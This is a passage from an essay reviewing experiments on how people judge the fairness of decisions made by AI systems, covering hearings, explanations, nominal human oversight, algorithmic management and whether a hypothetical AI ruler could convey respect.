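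The 1990 experiment is the closest evidence about the candid ruler. The experimenter said that the goal was final, and voice still helped even though it could not change the goal. The confident-leader experiments, however, suggest that speaking late can leave people feeling worse than speaking in time. The frustration effect applies less directly, because people who don't expect to change a decision aren't let down by a refusal. Candour may therefore prevent some of the anger. But none of these experiments gave people many rounds of voice that they knew to be useless. Over time, people might come to value the hearing as a courtesy, or they might find it insulting and stop turning up, as people stop filling in suggestion forms.

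Cohen's worry remains even when the ruler is candid. A woman who knows that her testimony can't help her may still leave the hearing feeling that the procedure was fair. Nobody has lied to her, but if the procedure is unfair, that feeling makes her less likely to object.

The candid ruler also has to explain why it asks people for their views. A human authority can say that it wants to check its facts, learn for next time or find out where its rules go wrong. Each of these reasons gives people some influence, if only over later decisions, and the benevolent AI ruler by definition allows them none. It can say only that people like to be heard and that listening is polite. A tenant might accept these reasons at her first hearing, but she will find them less convincing by her eighth.

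## Hearings before an AI judge

In the experiments on voice so far, the listener was human. The woman in the housing office has to talk to a machine, and she might get less out of that even at her first hearing. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, studied how the American public judges such hearings. They ran their first experiment in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT made talking to a machine ordinary, so participants were judging AI as people imagined it then.

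Each of the 1,710 participants read one of three stories about a man named John Smith, who lost his case in all of them. In one, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on its lens. In another, he wanted bail after police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he had waved a gun at a bank teller, who died of a heart attack, and he received the maximum manslaughter sentence of fifteen years.

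The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. An interpretable decision-maker used a flowchart that John could have checked himself, while an uninterpretable one reasoned rigorously but in a way too complex to describe simply. In hearings before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

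Participants rated the fairness of the procedure on a seven-point scale. Having an algorithm decide instead of a human lowered the average rating by 0.466 points, a difference called the human-AI fairness gap. A hearing raised the rating by 0.297 points, and interpretability raised it by 0.305.

In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. This time, replacing the human judge with an algorithm lowered the score by 0.578 points, while a hearing raised it by 0.287 and interpretability by 0.295. Since the two gains add up to 0.582, an algorithm that offered both scored about the same as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. A human judge who also held a hearing and reasoned clearly would still have scored much higher than the algorithm. But many human officials decide from the file and explain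 little, and in a busy housing office such an official may be the realistic alternative to an algorithm.

People saw some value in a hearing before the machine, but they may have valued it somewhat less than a hearing before a person. In the first experiment, a hearing raised ratings by 0.47 points when a human decided and by 0.13 when an algorithm did. In the second, it raised them by 0.36 and 0.23. Neither gap was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that they had no evidence of a difference. However, they had sized the second experiment to detect a difference as large as the first had suggested, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a shortfall of about 0.17 points for the machine, with a margin of error that only just includes zero.

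The kind of case mattered more than the kind of judge. Participants rated a human arbitrator who refused the camera refund 3.59 on average, but rated an algorithm that imposed a fifteen-year sentence about 4.42. Perhaps they thought John was right about the camera, whereas in the criminal case he had pleaded guilty to manslaughter. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may also trust public courts more than private arbitration. If so, some of the algorithm's score came from trust in the court, and an AI ruler that had replaced the courts could not rely on that trust.

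The results give little support to the idea that people accept an AI judge more readily on questions of fact. The fairness gap was smaller in the camera dispute, which was purely factual, than in sentencing (0.35 points against 0.56), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why people marked the machine down

In the second experiment, the researchers also asked participants how accurate they thought the decision-maker was, whether it had considered all the relevant facts and understood John's perspective, and whether John would have felt he had a good opportunity to make his case. They then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect is explained by each of several intermediate beliefs.

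Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the fairness gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%, beliefs about understanding for 12.0%, and beliefs about the opportunity to speak for only 2.0%. Roughly 30% of the gap remained unexplained.

A purely relational account has trouble explaining this result. On that account, a machine's obvious handicap is that it can't appreciate anybody, so perceptions of understanding and voice should have explained most of the gap. Instead, people mainly doubted that the machine would examine the case properly and get the answer right. Someone who cared only about outcomes would have the same doubts, and a good enough record could remove them. If only relational concerns mattered, proof that the algorithm predicted better than any judge should have done little to close the gap.

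A defender of the relational model could reasonably reply that thoroughness can be a form of respect. A judge who reads the whole file shows the defendant that his case is worth the trouble. Thoroughness is also part of neutrality, one of the three relational signals. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, similarly suggest that people may infer their status from how an authority reaches decisions as well as from its manners. Also, nobody asked the participants whether the judge had respected John. So the analysis counts mainly against a narrower version of the relational model, in which people want a fellow human to hear and understand them.

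The 2.0% figure is also easy to misread, because a belief can explain little of the gap either by hardly affecting fairness ratings or by hardly differing between the human and the machine. Participants may have cared a lot about whether John had a chance to speak at all, but thought he had nearly as good a chance with the algorithm as with the judge.

The mediation analysis also has the same weakness as the 1990 goal-setting data, because the researchers measured these beliefs without varying them. Someone who dislikes the idea of a machine judge might mark it down on every question, including the one about accuracy. The researchers adjusted for participants' trust in legal authorities, but that isn't the same as their attitude to machines.

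Another reason to be cautious about accuracy is that it did not explain the gap in fairness ratings in the experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach. They gave 1,598 American online workers descriptions of how a government might deploy police, admit pupils to a school or place refugees in towns. Participants rated the procedure's fairness at 4.64 out of 7 when a machine made the final decision and no human could override it, against 4.89 when a human worked alone. But they thought the two were about equally accurate, and adjusting for perceived accuracy left the gap almost unchanged.

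The two studies differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why they disagree. People may have had a separate objection to a machine that nobody could overrule, which the stories about John did not mention. If so, a benevolent AI ruler could not answer that objection by proving its accuracy. These participants rated the machine lower than the alternatives, but their average rating of 4.64 was above the middle of the scale, meaning they still considered it more fair than unfair.

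A smaller experiment suggests that how people expect a machine to treat them also matters. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, told 264 participants that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or the two together. Participants rated the AI lower on both procedural fairness and interactional fairness, which concerns how a decision-maker treats people. They rated the human-AI combination about the same as a human.

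### A human with the final say

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the 2022 study, examines this kind of combination in two experiments. The 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say.

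Participants again rated the algorithm less fair than the human. Giving a human the final say eliminated the gap, even when that person barely reviewed the algorithm's recommendation. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

This arrangement gives John no decision control, which remains with the judge as usual. It also gives him little protection from the algorithm's mistakes if the judge only glances at its recommendation. People may therefore want a human to be present more than they want anyone to have effective control over the machine.

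A human who does very little might still reassure people for several reasons. They might hope that a person would relent, which is a control explanation. They might think it more respectful for a person to have looked at the case, which is a relational one. They might just want somebody to blame. They might also reasonably expect even a brief look to catch an absurd error, such as a sentence of 150 years where the maximum is 15. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

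People may also care more about the depth of review than these results suggest. Each participant assessed only one arrangement, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), a summary written for a seminar on the research. Someone who reads about a brief review and has nothing to compare it to may not consider how long a proper one would take.

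Other studies did find that people notice how much work the human does. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach included two combinations of human and machine. When the human always analysed the case as well, the rating was 5.20, the highest of all. When the human usually just followed the machine, it was 4.84, not reliably different from the 4.89 for a human alone. So participants gave higher ratings when the human really scrutinized the case, but did not clearly give lower ones when the human rarely did. Barysė and Sarel likewise conclude that people care how and when courts use algorithms, and found that legal professionals were more critical of automating the stage at which a decision takes effect.

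The Black liberals in the 2026 experiments are an important exception. General distrust of judges would not by itself explain their ratings, since they still preferred a human judge alone to a human judge with an algorithm. They may have suspected that the algorithm was biased against Black defendants and that a judge would not correct the bias. If so, they were considering whether the review would work, and nominal oversight would reassure people least when they have the most reason to fear the machine's errors.

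### Oversight in name only

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight will make a badly flawed algorithm seem legitimate. Suppose the city hires a clerk to approve the housing system's refusals, and the clerk has to get through 300 in an eight-hour day, or one every 96 seconds. The woman's refusal letter now has a human name on it, and she may well feel better about it, but her chances of getting the flat are almost unchanged.

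Strictly speaking, a system that the clerk can overrule is no longer a benevolent AI ruler. But if the clerk never overrules it, tenants live under the same decisions as before. Like pseudo voice, the arrangement offers the appearance of control without the substance, although here the official, not the tenant, appears to have control. A government that wanted its machine to govern without interference could therefore make the system seem more legitimate by appointing an official who has full power to overrule it but no time to do so.

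Human review can be more than nominal. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on algorithms that advise judges in criminal cases. Judges often override the advice, and it has had a modest effect on their rulings or none. But a judge has more independence than a clerk with a quota, so this is weak evidence about the housing office. European Union rules on high-risk AI are meant to prevent nominal review. The research group AlgoSoc explains that institutions using such systems must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Public opinion may do little to enforce those rules if people are about as satisfied with a reviewer who lacks all of these.

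### Reasons for an automated refusal

An AI ruler that allows no human reviewer can still explain its decisions. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested how much explanations help in an experiment with 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read letters with official decisions about moving an asylum seeker, allocating a daycare place and admitting a student to university. Some letters carried an official's signature, while others were unsigned and opened with a statement that the decision was fully automated.

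The researchers also varied the reasons given. In the daycare case, for example, a mother learned by letter that her child could not have a place at a bilingual centre. One version gave no reason. A second said only that the city had followed the applicable regulations, and a third set out the general criteria. The other two also applied the criteria to her case. One explained that the centres she had chosen were full, and the other that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

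People rated automated decisions more than 0.47 points less fair on a seven-point scale than decisions signed by a person when the decisions came with no reason, an empty reason or only general criteria. The gap fell to about 0.2 points when they came with an individual reason. Compared with giving no reason, explaining what had caused the decision raised the fairness rating of automated decisions by 1.22 points and of human ones by 0.82.

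The letter about centres further away is a small test of the control model. It told the mother what she could do differently, so it should have been more useful than a letter that only explained the refusal. But across the three cases people did not rate this kind of explanation as fairer, and in the daycare case they preferred the one that simply gave the cause. Getting a better result next time does not seem to be the only reason people want an explanation. The test is not decisive, because a mother who learns that her chosen centres are full can work out for herself that she should try others.

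This is fairly good news for the housing system, which already explains to the woman why another family comes first. A ruler can give reasons after making a decision, without letting anybody influence it. But the German readers may have assumed that the mother could appeal, which the woman in the housing office cannot do. The reasons they read were also simple and hard to dispute. "The centres are full" makes a refusal look unavoidable, whereas people can easily argue about why one family's asthma outweighs another's bad knees. Henning and Langenbach note that they don't know how well reasons would work for more contested decisions.

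More troubling, a bare reference to the applicable regulations also raised ratings, by 0.30 points for automated decisions and 0.39 for human ones, although it gave the mother no information about her case. An authority can thus gain some perceived legitimacy from an empty reason, as from a nominal reviewer, with almost no effort and almost no benefit to the people it decides about.

### Judging somebody else's hearing

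All these participants were onlookers who had not themselves lost a camera, a daycare place or fifteen years of their lives, and had not been given a hearing. The people who read about John had to guess whether he felt he had been able to make his case. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want each procedure if the decision affected them personally, and found that their preferences were much the same as those they had for the public at large. But these participants were still only imagining a refusal, which is easier than living with one. Onlookers may also miss the effect the relational model describes, since John can learn something about his worth from a hearing before a machine without readers learning anything about theirs.

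Another problem with comparing hearings to no hearings is that people in the group without a hearing read that such hearings sometimes take place, what one would have allowed John to do, and that he would not get one. As in the second study by Hildreth and colleagues, some of the benefit of the hearing may therefore have come from John not being snubbed.

Most importantly for the benevolent AI ruler, John's hearing could have changed the outcome. Participants read that it let the algorithm evaluate his credibility and emotions before deciding. He lost anyway, but a supporter of the control model can say that participants valued his chance of winning. The experiments did not vary courtesy either. The machine did not greet John, ask him questions or show any interest in what he said. The experiments therefore tested a modest amount of influence with hardly any respect, while the ruler offers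 respect without decision control.

A closer test would combine the judge stories with the 1990 design. Participants would make claims of their own, and an algorithm would reject those claims and make clear that its decision was final. Some participants would then talk to a courteous machine, some to a courteous human who had no power to change the decision, and some to nobody. If talking to the machine raised fairness ratings as much as talking to the human, then not being human would not prevent a machine from providing the benefits of being heard without influence over the outcome. Chen and colleagues did consider hearings that cannot change the outcome in 2022, but as a way someone might cynically use AI to make an unfair process look fair.

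## Whether a machine can tell people that they count as members of a group

In the bail story, people mainly doubted the AI judge's accuracy. The woman in the housing office could come to trust the system's accuracy and still learn nothing from its courtesy about her place in the city. An official's politeness can show her how the city regards her because he belongs to it or speaks for it, and a machine may do neither.

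Experiments with human authorities show that the effect of considerate treatment depends on who gives it. Smith and colleagues gave 117 Berkeley students a test of how well they read other people. The students learned that their marker was from either Berkeley or Stanford, a rival university. She either marked the test carefully and offered to discuss the answers, or glanced at the first page and said she didn't have time for this. When she was from Berkeley, students she treated well rated how much others respected them at 5.36 out of 7, against 4.64 for those she treated badly. When she was from Stanford, the ratings were 4.70 and 4.96, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students noticed the Stanford marker's manners and rated her much higher when she was considerate, but they didn't treat her manners as information about themselves.

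In a second experiment, students did office tasks on a computer and exchanged emails with a supervisor. Among those who got poor results, students with a Berkeley supervisor felt more respected when he was polite (5.85, against 5.25 when he was rude), but students with a Stanford supervisor felt more respected when he was rude (6.30, against 5.41 when he was polite). Smith and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that people can dismiss an outsider's rudeness as illegitimate.

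The supervisor was fictional, and the researchers had programmed his messages in advance. They excluded eight students who asked him a direct question, such as whether he was a real human being, because his failure to answer would have revealed the deception. So automatic messages can change how respected people feel, at least while they believe that a member of their own group is writing the messages. People would not believe this about the housing system's messages unless the system misled them about what it is.

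### Working for an algorithm

*Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) reports five preregistered studies, conducted with American adults, of how having an algorithm for a boss affects a person's status, meaning how much others respect and admire them. The table gives the average status ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | Situation | Human boss | Algorithm |
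|---|---|---|---|
| 229 full-time workers | Imagined an AI replacing their current boss | 5.14 | 4.67 |
| 203 people without full-time work | Considered remote data jobs with each kind of boss | 4.69 | 4.21 |
| 203 adults | Imagined a job rating social media posts, with a new boss of one kind or the other | 4.21 | 3.92 |
| 802 adults | Imagined that they or a colleague had taken a remote data job | 4.09 | 3.69 |
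| 202 adults | Did a real task for a boss they believed was a person or an algorithm | 3.63 | 3.17 |

The gap in the study about social media posts narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), while the other four gaps were significant. Most of these ratings measure how people expected others to see them, and those expectations can be wrong. But in the study of 802 adults, half the participants gave their own opinion of a colleague, and it was also lower when an algorithm was in charge (3.84 against 4.32). The fear of losing status therefore seems to have some basis.

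When the people without full-time work could choose which real job advertisements to see, about half asked to see ones for jobs with an algorithm as manager. Some may have done so out of curiosity, or because they needed work during the pandemic.

Jago and colleagues think that having an algorithm for a boss lowers a worker's status because people believe algorithms can manage only simple tasks, and so infer that the worker's job is simple. In the two studies that measured perceived complexity, participants rated such jobs as less complex, and those ratings statistically accounted for much of the loss of status. The researchers did not vary the complexity of the work separately, and they acknowledge that the lower status could instead have led participants to see the jobs as less complex.

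If that explanation is right, the loss of status may not occur under an AI ruler. The loss depends on a belief about what machines can do, which was easier to hold before ChatGPT, and on comparison with other people. When an algorithm manages the cleaners but not the surgeons, people may infer that cleaning is considered simpler work. They can't infer anything about one resident's rank from an AI that governs the whole city. The housing system falls between these cases. If it deals only with public housing while homeowners take their problems to human officials, tenants may well conclude that the city thinks their problems are too simple to need a person.

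The study with a real task is closer to the case of an AI ruler because the machine actually dealt with people. Participants invented a name for a coffee shop, received comments on it, tried again and got a score that could earn them a $1 bonus. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote all the comments, and everyone waited twenty seconds for them, as if someone were typing. Half the participants believed that the manager was a person, and they rated how politely and respectfully the company had treated them at 5.49, compared with 4.95 among those who believed it was an algorithm. Everyone received the same kind of treatment, so the gap must come from their beliefs about its source.

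Working with the manager did not close that gap. The gap in trust shrank from 0.53 points to 0.29 and was no longer statistically significant, although the drop could be due to chance. People may learn to rely on a machine sooner than they feel respected by it. Still, 4.95 is well above the middle of the scale, so even the people who thought they were working for an algorithm found the treatment fairly respectful.

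Doubts about a machine's goodwill add to the problem. *How perceived lack of benevolence harms trust of artificial intelligence management* reports a survey of 400 delivery riders in mainland China and three experiments with 2,350 participants in total. People thought AI managers were less benevolent than human ones and trusted them less for that reason, even after the researchers controlled for how able and honest the managers seemed. The preference for human managers was stronger in jobs that call for empathy. A hearing about a child's asthma probably calls for a good deal of empathy, so tenants may start out doubting the housing system's goodwill.

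### Whether machines wound more readily than they honour

Experiments on exclusion suggest that people care how a machine treats them. Many of these experiments use Cyberball, an online game in which the participant and two or more other players throw a ball to each other. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a review of 120 Cyberball studies, describes the excluding version as one in which the others throw the participant the ball twice at the start and then never again.

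Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, told some participants that the other players in a game were a computer. Being excluded lowered these participants' feelings of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence about as much as it did for those who thought they were playing with people. In a second study, exclusion still hurt participants who knew that the other players were only following a script. The researchers concluded that people react automatically to the slightest hint of exclusion.

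A computer's ability to make people feel that they don't belong is weak evidence that it can also make them feel that they do, because exclusion hurts no matter who does it. *Facing ostracism* reports that it hurts even when people believe that the other players belong to a group they detest, such as the Ku Klux Klan. Few of these participants can have wanted the Klan's respect or thought it spoke for a group of theirs. The pain therefore isn't good evidence that people see the excluder as an authority on their standing. It seems closer to a reflex that occurs before people consider who excluded them.

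So a machine might be able to hurt people without being able to honour them. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) offers some support for this idea in ten studies of how consumers react when a company accepts or rejects their applications. Contrary to what managers had predicted, people were less pleased by an acceptance from an algorithm than by one from a person, but the difference was smaller for rejections.

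An earlier version of the paper, *Thumbs Up of Down*, explains that people find it easier to see an acceptance as a reflection of themselves when a human made the decision. An applicant accepted by a person, for example, can conclude that the person saw something in them. After a rejection, people protect their self-esteem by blaming the decision-maker, and they can blame a human or a machine equally well. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, saying that people "just use different strategies" to do this.

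This matters for the housing system because it will approve some applications. A family that gets a flat from a human official may feel that the city has recognized their need. If the system makes the same decision, they may feel this less. A refusal would upset them about as much either way. Over thousands of decisions, a machine would then earn less goodwill than a human official making the same decisions. But the applications studied were to companies, where acceptance is partly a compliment. Someone who gets a flat because of a sick child has less reason to see the decision as praise.

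There is also evidence against the idea that machines can hurt people more easily than they can make them feel honoured. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 participants. In one of them, 600 people imagined arriving late for work and listened to a recording of a rude supervisor. They wrote about what had happened, and then all heard the same recorded reply supporting them. Those who believed the reply came from an AI system were less worried about what the supporter thought of them than those who believed it came from a coworker (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale). They also felt less stressed (2.97 against 3.39). Another study found similar results when the human supporter was a stranger.

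In this case the machine gave more comfort than a person did, and it seemed less threatening. Raveendhran and Foulk argue that it seemed less threatening because people expect an AI to have no social motives and so give less weight to its judgments of them. In a pilot study, people rated humans' capacity to judge others negatively at 6.20 out of 7, and that of AI systems at 3.76. This is a problem for an AI ruler, because someone who isn't worried that a machine thinks badly of her will probably not gain much standing when it seems to think well of her. A machine with power over people's homes might worry them more, but mainly because of what it could do to them.

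### Feeling heard by a machine

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by people, but that people felt less heard when they realized a message came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by the AI and by the human when the messages were accurately labelled.

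Other studies have also found that people rate work lower when it is labelled as AI-made. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice as 0.27 standard deviations more empathetic when it was labelled as written by a human than when it was labelled as written by an AI. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI did no better than advice labelled as AI alone. Adding a human to an AI judge, however, closed most of the gap in perceived fairness, so human involvement may do more to make a machine's decisions seem fair than to make its words seem caring.

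Not every study finds a penalty. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people preferred relationship advice written by AI whatever the label said. But 31% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered their task, so many may not have paid attention to the label.

The best recent evidence comes from people who knew whether a human or an AI had written the reply. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose in advance which of the two would respond to a situation. In four studies, they chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and felt more heard when they received them. In the fourth study, where people described events from their own lives and received replies written for them, the AI's advantage in making them feel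 heard was about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Part of this advantage may reflect which problems people chose to take to the AI, since they received replies only from the source they had picked.

This suggests that an AI ruler could make its hearings pleasant, but it is weaker evidence that the ruler could make people feel they have standing in a group. The questions about feeling heard measured whether a reply made people feel comforted, cared for and validated, and people can feel all of these without feeling that a group values them. Feeling liked and feeling valued were also distinct among the Los Angeles high school students. The humans who wrote replies were strangers or research assistants, so they didn't speak for a group either. A courteous machine may therefore do as well as a stranger but not as well as an official who speaks for the town.

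People's preference for human replies may be a sign of something these ratings didn't measure, possibly effort. A clerk who stays late to hear the woman out gives up part of her evening, which suggests that the woman matters to her. The housing system gives up nothing by listening all night. Yet participants in all four studies thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. Wenger and colleagues suspect that some people answered as though the AI were human. Perceived effort was still more closely tied to feeling heard when the reply came from a human, at least in the two studies with the most data, so people may give a machine less credit for the effort they perceive.

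### Four ways to see an AI ruler

How much an AI's respect can convey depends on whether people see the AI as a fellow member of their group, the group's delegate, an instrument of its owners or an outsider.

If residents accepted the AI as a member of their group, they could take its respect as a sign of their own standing, for the same reason they do a human official's. They might accept it readily, since a university's name on a letterhead and a sweatshirt was enough for the Berkeley students. Jago and colleagues also found weak evidence that people who attribute thoughts and feelings to algorithms expect to lose less status under one, although the result depended on which questions they counted. But the Berkeley students already believed their marker was human. Residents also share their town's fortunes, whereas the housing system will never wait for a flat or have to live next door to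 someone it has turned down. Little seems to make it one of them except their habit of talking to it.

A delegate can tell people that they count as members of a group without being a member itself. If the residents had chosen the system and told it to treat everyone with respect, its courtesy would carry out their policy. The system could convey their respect even if it had none of its own, just as a letter from the city can. This is the most promising role for an AI ruler, but it has three weaknesses.

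An institution's choice to use a machine can itself signal a lack of respect. In the coffee shop study, Jago and colleagues asked participants how the company regarded them, not how the algorithm did, and people thought the company respected them less if it had put an algorithm in charge. *Institutionalized respect in the algorithmic state* argues more broadly that governments' use of AI can reduce the respect that institutions express toward citizens, even when citizens benefit materially, and that the extent of this depends on the setting. This is a theory rather than an experimental finding, but it fits the coffee shop result. A city might avoid the problem by explaining that it chose the machine because it cared about getting decisions right. No participants in these experiments were told that their own group had chosen the machine for their benefit, so whether that would help is an open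 question.

A machine's courtesy may also be too uniform to be much evidence of respect. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50% chance that the town respects her. If a human clerk is polite to 90% of the people the town respects and 50% of those it doesn't, a polite meeting with the clerk should raise her estimate to about 64%. The housing system is polite to everyone, so a polite meeting with it should leave her estimate at 50%.

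Treating all members of a group the same way can show each of them that she counts as a member, provided that outsiders are treated differently. A voter gets a ballot paper whatever her neighbours think of her, so it can't show that she is popular, but it does show that she is a full member of the town, because only members get one. The AI system would presumably be just as polite to a tourist as to a resident. Its courtesy would convey membership only if it came with something that outsiders don't get, such as the right to a hearing about a flat.

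The remaining weakness is that a delegate speaks for a group only while the group supports it, and nobody can dismiss the benevolent AI ruler. If the residents turned against the woman or the system, it would keep greeting her exactly as before. After thirty years, most of the people who appointed it might have died or moved away, and its courtesy would be evidence only of what they once wanted.

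People who see the system as an instrument will attribute its courtesy to its owner. If they think a software company runs it, they may find it pleasant but learn little from it about their place in the city. An owner's courtesy can show people that they have standing in the owner's own group, so a delivery rider who sees himself as part of the company might value respect from its algorithm. The benevolent AI ruler has no hidden owner by definition, but residents would have trouble checking this, and those who suspected one would discount its respect.

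Respect from an outsider conveys the least standing. If the Berkeley results extend to machines, residents would notice that the system was polite but would feel no more respected by their fellow citizens. Smith and colleagues add that good treatment by an outsider is unlikely to lead people to accept unfavourable decisions, which is what a ruler needs it to do. The system could still comfort people, as Raveendhran and Foulk found, and could hurt them by shutting them out. Residents could get standing from one another, but that would give the ruler little perceived legitimacy.

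An AI ruler could begin as the residents' delegate and slowly become an outsider as fewer of them felt they had chosen it. It could also become more of an insider, if children who grew up with it came to think of it as part of the town. The experiments last minutes or hours, so they can't show which is more likely.

### Bearing the weight of a decision

The roles concern what people believe about a machine. A philosopher might object that, whatever people believe, a machine cannot give them real recognition. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) makes this argument about high-stakes decisions, such as a prison sentence or the refusal of a life-saving treatment. It relies on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which is the respect people are owed simply as moral agents. This respect is broader than standing, because everyone owes it to a person, not only the members of that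 person's group.

Susienka argues that this respect requires somebody to bear the moral weight of the decision. A judge who sends a man to prison for life should understand what that means for him, endorse the sentence as her own and feel how serious it is. If an AI reached the same sentence and an official read it out, nobody would have taken responsibility for imprisoning him, and that would be a loss even if the sentence were correct. On this view, the housing system fails the woman even if the other family does need the flat more.

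Susienka argues that a machine that treats everyone alike does not thereby treat them as equals, because people can get the same treatment without anyone recognizing them. She also says that an AI's conclusions rest on statistics about similar people, whereas a person deserves a judgment about her own case. This second objection works against a system that scores tenants by their postcode. It is weaker against one that has read the boy's medical records and compared his needs with those of a particular child in another family. Human judges also rely on generalizations about what people like the defendant tend to do.

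Susienka thinks an AI could never bear moral weight, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability. This may be true of today's systems, but the benevolent AI ruler is hypothetical, and one could imagine that it suffers over its decisions. She also argues that even if an AI could bear the weight, it would lack the obligations that people have to one another, and people might be wrong to hand theirs over.

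Many human officials fail to meet the argument's standard. A clerk who approves 300 refusals a day bears hardly any of their weight. Susienka doubts that human oversight of AI would do much better, since people are reluctant to overrule a machine and may mainly take the blame for its mistakes. A defender of the AI ruler can fairly ask whether the woman loses anything if the alternative is that clerk. She loses at least the possibility of a better clerk, but that is a smaller loss than the one Susienka describes.

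If Susienka is right, respect also cannot be fully separated from control. Suppose the city sends a human official to tell the woman about the refusal. He has read her whole file, thinks the decision is right, and is troubled by it. He seems to offer much of what Susienka wants, but he could not have decided otherwise, so it is doubtful that the decision is his to answer for. Full recognition would then require some human to have decision control, though not necessarily the woman. A courteous judge can meet that requirement without giving her any power over the outcome, but the benevolent AI ruler cannot, because no human under it has the power to decide.

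## Machines presented as neutral: an experiment on dividing money and Albania's AI minister

The woman may learn little about her place in the city from the housing system's courtesy. But neutrality is also a signal in the relational model, and a machine seems better placed than any official to send it, since it has no relatives to favour and no use for a bribe. If people want neutrality from an authority, we would expect them to prefer a machine when they fear a person would be biased, and to be content with its decisions.

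### Dividing money

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) tested both expectations with 212 people from a Hamburg subject pool, nearly all of them students. Most participants earned tokens in three tasks. A coin toss rewarded luck, counting zeros against the clock rewarded effort, and a puzzle from an intelligence test rewarded talent. Participants then saw what they and a partner had earned, and each chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. If they disagreed, a random draw determined whose choice applied. Everyone did this six times with different partners.

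The human was a stranger who received a flat fee and was told only to "make a fair decision". The researchers told participants, truthfully, that the algorithm would work out a fair distribution from a survey of several hundred people who had considered the same tasks. They had asked 506 people in Britain and Germany what would be fair in each situation, and the algorithm chose each option with a probability equal to the share of people who had chosen it. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other had earned none, 76% of those surveyed would have left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did so 76% of the time.

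Participants chose the algorithm in 63% of cases. To find out whether they were trying to avoid bias, the researchers had everyone pick one of two paintings at the start. Even a choice this trivial can lead people to favour those who choose alike. In some sessions, everyone could see who had picked which painting, but this made almost no difference to how often participants chose the algorithm. Even those who had reason to think the human would favour their partner chose the algorithm only 65% of the time.

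So fear of bias does not seem to explain the preference, although a painting gives people little reason to expect bias. Real grounds for suspecting it may have more effect. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes an American experiment on policing in which Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones, but only when they felt their group was underrepresented among the human decision-makers.

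Participants who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were somewhat more likely to choose the human decider. If they hoped a person would let them keep what they had earned, they were probably mistaken, because the human deciders divided the tokens more equally than the people in the survey did.

### Choosing a machine and being content under it

At the end, participants saw all six decisions and rated each one on seven-point scales. Adjusted for what they had gained or lost, their ratings of human decisions were 0.24 points higher for fairness and 0.25 points higher for satisfaction than their ratings of the algorithm's. This is a small example of the human-AI fairness gap, and not a very solid one, because the difference in fairness fell to 0.12 points and was no longer statistically significant when Chugunova and Luhan added people from sessions without a choice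 of decider. Still, people who had mostly asked for the algorithm were no happier with its decisions.

The decision itself affected fairness ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm made it. Losing tokens overall lowered the rating by 0.90 points. A decision that followed no recognizable principle, such as splitting the earnings from effort while leaving the winnings from the coin toss alone, lowered it by 1.38. The algorithm made such decisions 13% of the time and the humans only 3%, because the algorithm drew its answer for each task separately. This difference lowered the algorithm's average rating by about another 0.14 points.

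The algorithm therefore met only part of the relational model's idea of neutrality. It couldn't favour anybody, but it was worse than people at sticking to a rule. The housing system applies the same rules to everyone, so it should do better. Participants also did not rate a decision lower for following a principle different from their own, which is somewhat encouraging for the housing system. The woman might think that sick children should come before frail grandparents and still accept consistent rules that put the grandparents first, though she would also have lost the flat.

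Unlike people under the benevolent AI ruler, the students could choose who made the decision. That choice is a form of control, even for someone who can't influence the decision itself. The students' control was limited, because a partner could block a student's choice and nobody saw any results until all six choices were over, when it was too late for a student who regretted choosing the algorithm to switch.

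Having this choice didn't make people more content, although the control model suggests it should have. Getting the decider they had asked for didn't either. The no-choice sessions had only 134 participants, so the researchers could have missed an effect on fairness ratings of up to about a quarter of a point in either direction. The stakes were also low, since participants earned an average of €8.72. The result is modest evidence that people can be as content under a decider they did not choose as under one they did, but it is not evidence about how they would feel under a decider they want to get rid of.

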